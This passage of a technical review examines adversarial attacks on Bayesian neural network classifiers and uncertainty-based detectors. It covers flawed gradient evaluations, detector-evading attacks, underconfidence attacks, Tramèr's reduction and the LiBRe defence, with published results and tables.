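Carbone and colleagues tested whether real networks come close to this limit. They used HMC on a network with about 1.8 million weights and variational inference on a somewhat different network. The HMC network classified about 95% of MNIST test digits correctly. The average gradient shrank as they sampled more networks and was close to zero with 100. They then attacked 500 images, using the average gradient of 250 sampled networks and changing each pixel by at most 0.1.

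The HMC network had an accuracy of 97.0% under projected gradient descent, but only 85.0% when every pixel was moved up or down by 0.1 at random. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the variational network had an accuracy of 91.6% under the gradient attack but only 74.4% under random changes.

Carbone and colleagues took this as confirmation that the gradients had vanished. But the random changes stayed within the attacker's limit, so the best possible attack must do at least as much damage. The HMC network's worst-case accuracy was therefore at most 85%, regardless of the accuracy measured under the gradient attack. An attack that does less damage than random noise has probably failed because of a flaw in the attack itself.

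Feng and colleagues found three such reasons in the code. One was the double softmax, which appeared here as well. The networks also had very large raw outputs, which made many gradients exactly zero. In a two-class network, a logit of 20 is enough to cause this, because single-precision arithmetic rounds the resulting probability of 0.999999998 to 1. Bekasov and Murray took care to avoid this problem on the spheres.

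Finally, the attack averaged the gradients of the individual networks' losses instead of using the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. Rawat and colleagues had already derived the second version. If $p_i$ is the probability that the *i*-th network gives to the correct label, then

$$\nabla_x \left(-\ln \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\right) = \frac{\sum_i p_i \,\nabla_x(-\ln p_i)}{\sum_i p_i}$$

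so each network's gradient counts in proportion to $p_i$. Consider two logistic models, one giving the correct label 0.99 and the other 0.01. The gradients of their losses with respect to their logits have sizes 0.01 and 0.99. A plain average spends nearly all its effort on the model that is already wrong. The weights in the formula make the two contributions equal, so the attack also works on the model that it still has to fool.

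Feng and colleagues divided the networks' raw outputs by 100 to get usable gradients while searching for adversarial images, then tested those images on the original networks. The table shows accuracy on MNIST under attack.

| Network | Attack | Reported | Re-evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | Single step | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| HMC | Projected gradient descent | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Variational | Single step | 93.6% | 51.5% |
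| Variational | Projected gradient descent | 93.8% | 0.07% |

These columns are not directly comparable. The original attack allowed changes of up to 0.1 and took 15 steps, while the new one allowed 0.3, the usual limit for MNIST, and took 40. The larger changes must account for some of the drop, but the table doesn't show how much. It does show that an attacker can get a usable gradient from these networks.

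Feng and colleagues say they dispute only the experiments offered in support of the theory for infinite data, not the theory itself. It is unclear whether either group of original authors has contested the corrections.

Carbone and colleagues had themselves warned that nobody has a rigorous way to tell how close a real network is to the infinite limit. They also trained more than a thousand networks and found that the more accurate HMC networks were more robust to the single-step attack, the reverse of the usual trade-off between accuracy and robustness. If the more accurate networks also had larger raw outputs, zeroed gradients could produce the same pattern.

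#### The same mistakes elsewhere

Similar errors turned up in work on training Bayesian networks to resist attacks. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues proposed adding a penalty during training, but their evaluation computed the attack's gradient from one randomly chosen network instead of the average. It also set the step size to many thousands of times the maximum permitted change, so every step pushed each pixel to one end of its range and the attack could not make fine adjustments. On MNIST, with a maximum change of 0.16, correcting the evaluation lowered accuracy from 44.2% to 24.0% under the single-step attack and from 11.4% to 4.2% under projected gradient descent.

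In another study by Wicker and colleagues, the double softmax and the averaged gradients made an HMC network appear 40% accurate on attacked clothing images. Feng and colleagues put the correct figure at about 6%, and they also found no meaningful robustness in their own benchmark of newly trained networks.

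## Attacks that target the uncertainty itself

The early experiments on detection used attacks that aimed only to change the label, so they tested detectors only against attackers who didn't know about them. An attacker who knows about the detector can also aim for low uncertainty. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and all its parameters. A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how it was trained, but doesn't have its parameters or the exact training data.

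A detector that misses zero-knowledge attacks, which are made without knowledge of the detector, will also miss attacks made with that knowledge. Catching zero-knowledge attacks is much weaker evidence that a detector works, because it may be relying on a feature of those attacks that the attacker could easily have avoided. Carlini and Wagner tested ten published detectors. Six did much worse than their inventors believed even against a strong attack that wasn't designed to evade them, and all ten failed against attacks that were.

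### What the attacker looks for

Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, write the attacker's goal as an optimisation problem for a classifier with two classes:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{confidence}(x+\delta) > 0.95, \quad \text{uncertainty}(x+\delta) \le \text{uncertainty}(x)$$

The attacker wants the smallest change to the input that makes the classifier confident in a wrong class and no more uncertain than it was about the original input. Against a Bayesian classifier, the change must make the plausible models agree on a wrong label.

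Such an attack usually has to pass through a region where the sampled predictions disagree. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) describe two stages. The variance among the predictions grows while the label flips, then falls as the wrong class overtakes the others.

Suppose that 100 sampled models all label an input correctly, each giving its answer a probability near 1. As an attacker moves the input in some direction, the models switch one by one to the same wrong class, at distances spread evenly between 1 and 2. At a distance of 1.6, the averaged prediction is already wrong, but 40 models still give the correct label. Mutual information is about 0.67 nats, close to its maximum of 0.69, so any sensible detector flags the input. At a distance of 2, every model gives the wrong label and mutual information is almost zero.

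The detector raises the distance the attacker needs from just over 1.5 to nearly 2. It would stop an attacker limited to 1.8, but not one who can reach 2. How much protection this gives depends on how far apart the models' boundaries lie. If they almost coincide, the extra distance is negligible, and if they are very far apart, some will pass close to ordinary inputs and cause false alarms.

### Dropout on digits and photographs

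Carlini and Wagner measured this extra distance for the dropout detector of Feinman and colleagues. They used 30 random passes per image and flagged images whose predictions had a total variance above 0.02. On MNIST, the detector caught 96% of fast-gradient and saliency-map attacks, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. When Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack was not adapted to the detector, the detector caught 75% of its images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

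In their first attempt to evade the detector, they treated "adversarial" as an eleventh class and looked for images that the combined system would put in a wrong class of their choice. The detector still caught 60% of these images, but this was weak evidence of robustness because the objective's value varied too widely for the optimiser to work properly.

In the attack that worked, Carlini and Wagner drew a set of fixed dropout networks and looked for an image that all of them would assign to the chosen class. If enough of these networks assign the image to that class, almost any new draw will too, so the variance is low even without a variance term in the objective. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

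It did need larger changes. In the table, distortion is the Euclidean length of the change, averaged over images. The last column shows how much each pixel value would change if the distortion were spread evenly over all of an image's pixel values, which are scaled from 0 to 1.

| Images | Distortion without the detector | Distortion to evade it | Increase | Change per number when evading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
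| MNIST digits | 2.05 | 3.68 | 1.8 times | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | about 0.2 | 1.1 | 5 times | 0.02 |

To evade the detector, the attack had to make its changes to photographs five times larger, a greater relative increase than for digits. The original changes to photographs were so small that people still couldn't see the larger ones, while the changes to digits came close to what a person would notice. If people look at the images anyway, the detector adds some security for digits but hardly any for photographs.

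The other half of Feinman and colleagues' detector measures the density of an image's features. Evading this measure on MNIST took a distortion of 3.81. On CIFAR-10 it was useless even against an attacker who didn't try to evade it, because 80% of the attacked images had a *higher* density than the originals.

Carlini and Wagner consider dropout the only one of the ten defences that they did not completely break. Fooling every random version of a network is much like fooling a network the attacker has never seen, which was already known to be harder than fooling a known one. On CIFAR-10, images that fool an unseen network need about four times the usual distortion, which accounts for most of the fivefold increase needed to defeat dropout.

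For the same reason, keeping the network secret hardly helps. Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on different parts of MNIST and attacked one of them. About 90% of the resulting images also fooled the other, and 15% more distortion raised this to 98%.

### Gaussian processes and a transfer to Bayesian networks

Dropout is a crude approximation to the posterior, so its failure might be weak evidence about better ones. Gaussian processes are a useful comparison because their uncertainty changes smoothly with the input. In *How Wrong Am I?*, Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017) reported that even untuned thresholds on a Gaussian process's uncertainty rejected adversarial inputs in many settings. A year later, much the same group attacked the uncertainty as well, using the objective given above.

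The experiments used Gaussian process classifiers, each trained on 750 examples, for five two-class tasks: spam filtering, two pairs of MNIST digits and two pairs of clothing types. The attack succeeded on every input, although the confidence often ended just short of the target, at around 0.948.

Requiring low uncertainty barely increased the average change an attack had to make to the input. For the digits 1 and 9, the change was 0.053 with or without this condition. For 3 and 8 it rose from 0.029 to 0.030, and for spam from 0.006 to 0.008. The large increases that dropout forced were measured from a different starting point. Carlini and Wagner compared an evasive attack with one that barely crosses the class boundary, whereas Grosse and colleagues compared theirs with one that already reaches a confidence of 0.95. Most of the change seems to be needed to make the classifier confident in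 the wrong label, and reaching low uncertainty then takes little more.

Grosse and colleagues then gave the attacked inputs to three other classifiers: a Gaussian process trained on different data, an ordinary network and a Bayesian neural network. Accuracy dropped substantially on nearly all the tasks. The Bayesian network was confident about many of the inputs it got wrong, and uncertain about some that it got right. For comparison, they attacked the ordinary network with Carlini and Wagner's method, set to produce confident errors. When the Bayesian network misclassified those images, its uncertainty was generally high, so a detector might have caught them.

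It seems, then, that two quite different Bayesian models can be confidently wrong on the same inputs. An attacker who knows only that a classifier is Bayesian could build a small Gaussian process and craft adversarial inputs against that instead. Grosse draws the same conclusion about attackers without access to the model in *On the Limitations of Bayesian Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*. But the tasks were tiny, and it isn't obvious that a Gaussian process could stand in for a network that classifies large photographs.

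### A benchmark of four inference methods

Feng and colleagues ran the broadest test of detection by Bayesian networks. They re-examined earlier experiments and trained new networks by four methods: HMC, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference with a separate Gaussian for each weight, and function-space variational inference. Function-space variational inference is newer and works with the functions a network can represent instead of with its weights.

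The attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.3 on MNIST, 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. These are the usual limits, and attacks within them can defeat almost any ordinary network. The attacker knew the whole model and could draw samples from its posterior.

Two of the three attacks, the single-step fast gradient sign method and 40 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), targeted only accuracy. The third, PGD+, follows those 40 PGD steps with another 40 that lower the predictive entropy, while staying within the same limit around the original image. Feng and colleagues chose this order because it worked better than spending all 80 steps on accuracy or mixing the two goals.

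Without a detector, the Bayesian networks were no more robust than ordinary ones, so any benefit has to come from rejecting inputs. Under the 40-step attack on MNIST, HMC classified 0.57% of the images correctly, the other Bayesian methods between 0.52% and 0.64%, and an ordinary network of the same design 1.1%.

#### What counts as a good score

Each test set was half clean images and half attacked ones. The classifier rejected the images with the highest predictive entropy, and Feng and colleagues measured its accuracy on the rest. They repeated this for every rejection rate from 0% to 99% and took the mean, which they call average selective accuracy.

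To read this score, one needs to know how high and how low it can go. Suppose the classifier gets every clean image right and every attacked one wrong. An ideal detector rejects all the attacked images before any clean one. After it has rejected a share *r* of the test set, the clean half is still there, so the accuracy is 0.5/(1 − *r*) until *r* reaches 0.5, and 1 from then on. The average is

$$\int_0^{1/2} \frac{0.5}{1-r}\,dr + \frac{1}{2} = \frac{\ln 2}{2} + \frac{1}{2} \approx 0.847$$

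The worst possible detector rejects all the clean images first. Its accuracy is (0.5 − *r*)/(1 − *r*) up to *r* = 0.5 and zero above that, so its average accuracy is 0.153.

| Share rejected | Ideal detector | Random rejection | Worst detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 55.6% | 50% | 44.4% |
| 25% | 66.7% | 50% | 33.3% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 75% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
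| Average over all rates | 84.7% | 50% | 15.3% |

Feng and colleagues give the limits as 87.5% and 12.5%. Those values would be right if accuracy changed linearly, reaching 75% when the ideal detector has rejected a quarter of the images, but the correct figure at that point is 66.7%. The difference is small, but it affects how the lowest scores should be read. A score of 17.5% is 5 points above their lower limit but only about 2 points above the correct one.

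#### The results

| Data | Method | Single step | 40 steps on accuracy | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| MNIST | Monte Carlo dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| MNIST | Variational, per weight | 75.0% | 35.3% | 20.3% |
| MNIST | Variational, function space | 88.5% | 38.8% | 17.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | HMC | 76.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Monte Carlo dropout | 75.3% | 31.9% | 28.9% |
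| Fashion-MNIST | Variational, per weight | 62.0% | 30.7% | 24.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Variational, function space | 69.6% | 30.9% | 24.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Monte Carlo dropout | 77.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Variational, per weight | 82.4% | 19.8% | 19.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Variational, function space | 85.2% | 20.8% | 20.1% |

The detectors handled only the single-step attack well. Some of those scores exceed 84.7% because the attack left many images correctly classified, which raises both the maximum possible score and the score of random rejection. On MNIST, the function-space method still classified 42% of the attacked images correctly, so random rejection would have scored about 71%, compared with the method's actual 88.5%. The detectors therefore do better than chance on single-step attacks, which helps explain why early studies that relied on these attacks were optimistic.

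Under the 40-step attacks, only HMC on MNIST beat random rejection. It scored 63.2% and 60.2%, which is 13 and 10 points above chance, out of a possible 35. The other methods on MNIST fell to between 17.5% and 38.8%, so they tended to reject clean images and keep the attacked ones. On Fashion-MNIST, even HMC dropped below 50%.

Most of the damage came from an attack that did not target uncertainty, so a detector can fail even when the attacker does not know it exists. Carlini and Wagner's unadjusted attack had left images just past the class boundary, where dropout networks disagree. Forty steps with a generous limit on the change move an image well beyond the boundary, where the networks agree again. This also fits Crawford and colleagues' experiment, in which errors specific to one network had almost disappeared at a maximum change of 8/255.

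On MNIST, PGD+, which also targets the entropy, cut the function-space variational method's score from 38.8% to 17.5% and the per-weight variational method's from 35.3% to 20.3%. On CIFAR-10 the scores were already too low to fall much further. Dropout's score on MNIST rose slightly, so PGD+ isn't always the stronger attack.

Half of the average selective accuracy score comes from rejection rates above 50%, which hardly any operator would accept. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the share of attacks caught at a false-alarm rate of 1%, which this score doesn't measure. A detector with a mediocre average could still catch a useful share of attacks at a strict threshold, though scores near the minimum leave very little room for this.

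#### Unfamiliar images with lowered uncertainty

Feng and colleagues also attacked images that belong to none of the classes, such as pictures of clothing given to a digit classifier. No label is right for these images, so the attacker only has to lower the classifier's uncertainty. Before the attack, the detectors scored between 75% and 84% on test sets with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images. On MNIST, all four detectors scored close to 84%, just under the corrected ceiling.

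After 40 steps of lowering the entropy, HMC scored 47% on MNIST and 45% on Fashion-MNIST, while the other methods scored between 15% and 21%. On CIFAR-10, all three methods scored between 15.2% and 15.3%, the lowest the corrected limit allows. The classifier rejected almost every ordinary photograph before it rejected any of the altered house numbers. These detectors are thus no more reliable against adversarial inputs that mean nothing to a person than against altered images of real objects.

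### Whether better inference helps

HMC did best under every 40-step attack for which Feng and colleagues tested it, often by a wide margin. Its accuracy under attack was no better than that of the other methods, so its advantage lies in lower confidence in its mistakes. The average loss on the images the classifier kept also supports this. On MNIST under PGD+, it was 4.45 for HMC and between 10.0 and 10.8 for the others. These losses correspond to a geometric mean probability for the right label of about 1% for HMC and less than 0.005% for the others.

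The comparison does not establish that a more accurate posterior gives a better detector. To save memory, Feng and colleagues trained the HMC network on only 10,000 MNIST images, and they mention no such reduction for the other methods. A posterior based on fewer images is wider, which would raise the uncertainty even if the inference were no better.

The HMC run was also short. It discarded 100 samples and kept 100, with 20 small steps between samples, far less computation than Izmailov and colleagues used. So the samples may all come from a small part of the posterior, and a longer run might produce models that disagree about more of the attacks.

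Feng and colleagues note that HMC was practical only for a small network. They say it has 100,000 parameters, though the layers they list seem to add up to more than 400,000. They leave open how a larger network would fare with HMC. They also suggest that, among the methods that do scale, the newer function-space method resists strong attacks better than the older ones, but the CIFAR-10 results hardly support this. Under PGD+, all three scores were within half a point of each other, and under the 40-step attack on accuracy, dropout did best.

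The attack on HMC may not have been the best possible. It used ten posterior samples at each step, while the final prediction averaged 100. Feng and colleagues found no need for more samples in the attack, but a detector's score under any attack is only an upper limit on its score against a better attacker.

The strongest evidence for good inference remains the experiment on the spheres, where the search could not raise the sampled posterior's confidence in a wrong label much above an even split. Nothing in that task caused all the models to make the same errors. On Fashion-MNIST, HMC's score of 41.3% suggests that the sampled networks share errors, which averaging cannot remove however well the samples represent the posterior.

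The main gap in this evidence is attacks with smaller changes. Feng and colleagues varied the size of the change only when measuring accuracy, where the Bayesian networks showed no clear advantage, and left its effect on detection to future work. The models are most likely to disagree when the changes are small, so uncertainty has the best chance of detecting those attacks.

### Raising the uncertainty on ordinary inputs

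An attacker can also raise the uncertainty. Ledda and colleagues call this an underconfidence attack and class it as a threat to availability, because it makes the system unusable even if every label is correct. In their example, a doctor spends extra time on scans that a program marks as uncertain. An attacker who makes every scan look uncertain wastes the doctor's time and makes the program pointless. Ledda and colleagues tested only attacks that lower uncertainty.

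*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) credits Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) with the first attack on the uncertainty measure itself. According to Feng and colleagues, the attack raised the uncertainty of correctly classified images and lowered that of misclassified ones. The attacker has to know the true labels to tell the two groups apart.

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, pushed uncertainty in both directions without that requirement. Their attacker chooses a target prediction *G* and looks for the permitted change that brings the averaged prediction $\hat{p}$ as close to it as possible:

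$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_2 \le \epsilon} \; \|\hat{p}(x') - G\|_2^2$$

An attack can raise the uncertainty by using a target that gives every class the same probability, or lower it by using one that puts all the probability on a single class. On a small Bayesian network trained on MNIST by variational inference, such attacks raised the predictive entropy of digits and lowered that of letters, which should have been high because the network was trained only on digits.

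Raising entropy was easier than lowering it. A change with a total length of 0.5, or about 0.02 per pixel if spread evenly, raised the entropy of digits so much that it became nearly useless for telling them from letters. A change of the same size that lowered the entropy of letters had a weaker effect, though it also almost closed the gap in entropy between the two. When Arce and colleagues filtered a mixed set of digits and letters by entropy, accuracy on the images that passed fell sharply at every threshold.

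False alarms should require smaller perturbations than undetected errors, for a geometric reason. The argument assumes that the detector flags an input when confidence in the top class is below a threshold greater than 0.5, and that the averaged prediction changes continuously with the input. On a straight line from a correctly classified input to a confidently misclassified one, the top class must change somewhere. At that point two classes tie, so neither has more than 0.5, and the detector raises an alarm. For every undetected error, there is therefore a false alarm closer to the original input.

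This argument doesn't apply to mutual information. All the models might become unsure together as the input crosses the boundary. They would then never disagree, and mutual information would stay low. A detector based on mutual information could therefore be harder to trigger, but Arce and colleagues measured only predictive entropy.

A test of accuracy can easily miss such an attack. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), by the same three authors, attacked another Bayesian network on MNIST with changes of length 2. An attack on accuracy cut the share of correct labels from 96% to 6%. An attack designed only to raise the entropy lowered it only to 89%, so most users would have received the right answer without the detector.

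Under such an attack, the false-alarm rate measured on unaltered data is a poor guide to how many false alarms the operator will get. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs a day and flags 1% of them, producing 100 alarms. If an attacker alters 500 ordinary inputs so that all of them exceed the threshold, the total rises to about 595. Raising the threshold to remove the extra alarms would let real attacks through, and if the model's predictions on the altered inputs are close to maximum entropy, no useful threshold would exclude them. The attacker must be able to alter other people's inputs or submit enough of their own to keep the reviewers busy.

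#### When uncertainty is hard to raise

Raising uncertainty isn't always possible. Arce and colleagues show this with linear regression on two features, where the variance of a prediction has a simple form. With *n* independent training points of unit variance, a standard Gaussian prior and noise of variance 1, it is approximately

$$1 + \frac{\|x\|^2}{n+1}$$

The 1 is the aleatoric part of the variance, and changing the input does not affect it. To quadruple the variance of a typical prediction, the attacker has to make the second term about 3. This takes an input of length 5.7 with 10 training points and 46 with 700. The training inputs typically have a length of about 1.4. More training data therefore makes this kind of false alarm much harder to cause.

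That protection disappears when the features are almost perfectly correlated. The training data then contain very little information about one direction, and the attacker can move the input that way. In one such example, Arce and colleagues increased the variance even though they had generated 1,000 data points. An attacker can use feature 2 in the two-feature classifier in the same way, because its weight keeps the full spread of the prior however many examples there are. Detection relies on the posterior's uncertainty in unused directions, but that uncertainty also gives an attacker a reliable way to set off alarms.

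#### Attackers with partial knowledge

Arce and colleagues also tested attackers who know only part of the system. Their test used a small Bayesian network that predicts wine quality from 11 measurements. The attacker tried to shift the whole predictive distribution, doubling its mean and standard deviation. The attack was little affected when the attacker didn't know the network's design or had only a third of the training data. It became much less effective only when the attacker could use just the seven least informative measurements.

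In the two-feature regression, by contrast, an attacker with different training data and a different prior failed to raise the uncertainty with changes of any size. On this evidence, Arce and colleagues see some value in secrecy but regard it as only a partial solution.

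## Whether detection is easier than robust classification, and what training adds

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, if computing time doesn't matter, detection can tolerate changes to an input at most twice as large as robust classification can. Detection seems easier because a detector only has to flag an altered image of a 7, while a robust classifier must still read it as a 7.

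### From a detector to a classifier

A classifier is robust on an ordinary input *x* at distance ε if it gives the right label to every input within ε of *x*. A detector must also label *x* correctly, but it may reject altered inputs within ε, as long as it correctly labels any it accepts. Rejecting *x* counts as an error, so a detector that rejects everything fails.

Tramèr turns such a detector into a classifier that always answers. On receiving an input $\hat{x}$, the classifier does the following:

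1. It runs the detector on $\hat{x}$. If the detector accepts, the classifier outputs the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and outputs the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, it guesses.

Suppose an attacker moved *x* by at most ε/2 to get $\hat{x}$. The search region then contains *x*, which the detector accepts, so the search always finds something. It may find a different input *x′*, but by the triangle inequality

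$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

The detector never accepts a wrong label within ε of *x*, so the label of *x′* is right. A detector that is robust at ε therefore yields a classifier that is robust at ε/2, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect *k* errors can correct *k*/2 of them.

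The converse also holds. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, one can build a detector that rejects an input whenever some other input within ε/2 of it gets a different label. If this detector accepted a wrong label at distance ε from *x*, the classifier would also give that wrong label to the point halfway between, which its robustness at ε/2 rules out. However, the detector also rejects every ordinary input that lies too close to a class boundary, so its accuracy on clean data falls to the classifier's accuracy under attack.

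### What the reduction says about published detectors

The search in the second step is impractical for a neural network because nobody can reliably solve the optimisation problem it involves. But it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that robust classifiers seem to be limited by data rather than computation. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, already reaches 100% accuracy on attacked *training* images of CIFAR-10 but does much worse on new ones. If more computation doesn't help, a very good detector should be as surprising as a very good robust classifier at half the distance.

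Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. A detector's robust accuracy is at least

$$1 - (\text{false-alarm rate} + \text{share of attacks missed} + \text{error rate on clean inputs})$$

and for 12 of the 14, the resulting figure implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. Feinman and colleagues' results, for instance, imply at least 43% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of length 1.35, where the best classifier had 36%. For a detector by Miller and colleagues the figures were 75% and 30%. None of the papers announced a breakthrough in classification. Most had tested only fixed attacks, and later attacks broke many of the detectors.

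Results for defences with a mathematical guarantee closely match the factor of two. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% against changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. So detection may well be easier, in that it works against changes twice as large.

The reduction doesn't rule out a fast detector whose matching classifier would be impractically slow. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) make the same comparison from a cryptographic perspective in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*. The reduction's proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and the usual measure for a sticker or patch on an image does not. The reduction compares the two tasks only for small changes to ordinary inputs. It doesn't cover detecting meaningless images, because they have no correct label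 and so there is no corresponding classification task.

### An error close to almost every point

Small changes are enough in the first place because errors tend to lie close to ordinary inputs. Gilmer and colleagues proved this for their task of telling two concentric spheres apart. Let *E* be the set of points on the inner sphere that a model misclassifies, and μ(*E*) its share of the sphere. In *n* dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

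$$d(E) \lesssim \frac{\Phi^{-1}\big(1-\mu(E)\big)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of a Gaussian. The bound applies to any model, whatever its design or training.

The proof starts from a known result in geometry, that among all sets covering a given share of the sphere, a cap is the farthest from the other points on average. A cap is the set of all points whose first coordinate exceeds some height. It is therefore enough to calculate the distance for a cap. In 500 dimensions, one coordinate of a random point is close to Gaussian with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.045. A cap covering 1% of the sphere therefore starts 2.33 standard deviations above zero, at a height of 0.104. A typical point has a first coordinate near zero, so it is about 0.10 from the cap.

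The other class is 0.3 away. A classifier that gets 99% of the inner sphere right thus has an error within about a third of that distance from a typical point. Making errors rarer helps only slowly:

| Share of the inner sphere misclassified | Largest possible average distance to an error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.10 |
| 0.1% | 0.14 |
| one in a million | 0.21 |
| one in 10¹¹ | 0.30 |

Real networks come close to these limits. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 models of three designs, and the measured distances were all near the best possible for the models' error rates. An eight-layer network with 29 million parameters followed much the same curve as the simple quadratic network.

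#### The same inequality for flagged points

The proof uses the size of *E* but not the fact that its points are errors. It should therefore also hold for the points a detector flags, although Gilmer and colleagues don't take this step. If a detector has a false-alarm rate of 1% on the inner sphere, a typical ordinary point is at most about 0.10 from a false alarm. At least 98% of ordinary points are within 0.2 of one, by the cap argument applied to every distance. An attacker can therefore easily set off false alarms on the spheres, however the detector computes its score.

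According to the table, a detector can keep undetected errors 0.3 from a typical point only if it leaves no more than one point in 10¹¹ both wrong and unflagged. But it can flag a billion times that many points and still have a false-alarm rate of only 1%. Abstaining is therefore attractive on the spheres despite the nearby false alarms, provided that the flagged points include the errors.

#### Why images may differ

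Unlike points on a sphere, which vary equally in every direction, images vary a lot in a few directions and hardly at all in most. Gilmer and colleagues used this to construct a hypothetical error set for MNIST at the far end of the direction with the most variation. The set contained 1% of the images, yet images were on average 6.59 away from it. For a real convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to the nearest error was only 1.3. So the geometry of the digits doesn't make nearby errors unavoidable, and adversarial training has made networks more robust without reducing their ordinary error rate.

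A detector for images could likewise, in principle, keep its false alarms far from most ordinary images, but it is doubtful that a Bayesian detector would. Gilmer and colleagues also tried a direction with little variation, where the average distance from an image to a set containing just 0.01% of the images was 0.084. The training data constrain the weights least in such directions, so models drawn from the posterior may well start to disagree very close to ordinary images.

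### Demanding uncertainty on perturbed images

If the posterior doesn't put its uncertainty in the right place, one can train the model to do so. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *LiBRe*, start from a network that somebody has already trained, make 20 copies of its last few layers and leave the earlier layers shared. They then fine-tune the copies on the ordinary task, with an extra reward for disagreeing about noisy images. The noise is uniform, so making it costs almost nothing. If $z_a$ and $z_b$ are the internal features that two randomly chosen copies compute for a noisy image, the reward is

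$$\min\big(\|z_a - z_b\|^2,\; \gamma\big)$$

The cap γ keeps the copies from diverging without limit. At prediction time, the uncertainty score is the variance of these features across the copies.

On ImageNet, this training took six passes through the data and did not reduce accuracy, which was 76.19% compared with 76.13% for the original network. With changes of up to 16/255 per pixel and 20 steps for the iterative attacks, the AUC for detecting adversarial inputs was between 0.983 and 1.000 for all ten attacks. In object detection, the AUC for detecting adversarial inputs was between 0.936 and 0.972, and the standard accuracy score fell from 0.559 to 0.545.

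Most of the detection performance comes from the added reward. When Deng and colleagues fitted an ordinary variational posterior to the last layers without the reward, its AUC against the single-step attack was 0.029, meaning that its uncertainty was nearly always lower for the attacked image than for the clean one. With the reward, the AUC rose to 0.990. They acknowledge that the posterior trained with the reward deviates somewhat from the true posterior.

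The attacks were not adaptive: they targeted the averaged prediction and did not try to reduce the feature variance. This may matter a lot, because when Deng and colleagues measured the variance of the output probabilities instead, the AUC against projected gradient descent dropped from 0.994 to 0.361. The copies predicted the same wrong answer while their features still differed, and an attacker who knew about the detector could try to make the features similar too.

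Tramèr's test gives another reason for caution. Tramèr left out detectors for which only an AUC was available, but an AUC this high still limits the error rates. At 0.984, the lowest value for an attack with a per-pixel limit, there must be a threshold where the false-alarm and miss rates add up to at most 18%. With 24% errors on clean images, that leaves a robust accuracy of at least 58%. If this held against every attack, it would imply an ImageNet classifier with 58% accuracy at 8/255, whereas the robust classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 30% at the smaller limit of 5/255.

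A model that learns to be unsure about noisy images will presumably also flag photographs from a noisy camera. The AUC doesn't include these likely false alarms, because Deng and colleagues compare the attacked images only with normal ones.

### Modelling the attacker

Arce and colleagues, in their unified framework, treat the attack as one more unknown. They describe the attacker by a probability distribution $p(x' \mid x, w)$ over the altered inputs *x′* that might replace *x*, and put it into the likelihood:

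$$p(y \mid x, w) = \int p(y \mid x', w)\, p(x' \mid x, w)\, dx'$$

A parameter setting now stays plausible only if it gives the right label across the attacks that the distribution covers. Suppose one setting gives the right label a probability of 0.99 on half of an image's altered copies and 0.01 on the other half, while a second gives it 0.99 on all of them. Averaged over the copies, their likelihoods are 0.50 and 0.99. After ten such images, the first setting has about a thousandth of the second's weight, even if the two agree on unaltered images. Ordinary adversarial training is the special case with a single parameter setting and all the probability on one attack.

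They tried several attackers on a small Bayesian network for MNIST, including a mixture of known attacks with random settings and a second neural network that learned to attack. They also tested a defence that does not change training. At prediction time, it works backwards from the altered image to the training images it might have come from. The table shows accuracy when the change to an image has a length of at most 2. The last column shows accuracy under an attack that spends half its steps on causing errors and half on raising the entropy.

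| Defence | Clean images | Attack on accuracy | Errors, then entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 6% | 53% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 87% | 14% | 60% |
| Mixture of attacks | 97% | 70% | 87% |
| Learned attacker, half the images clean | 96% | 60% | 83% |
| Learned attacker, no clean images | 59% | 47% | 55% |
| Working backwards | 89% | 81% | 84% |

Training on the mixture does not reduce accuracy on clean digits, but only because half of the images are clean or the attacks vary enough. A model trained only on the learned attacker's images lost over a third of its clean accuracy.

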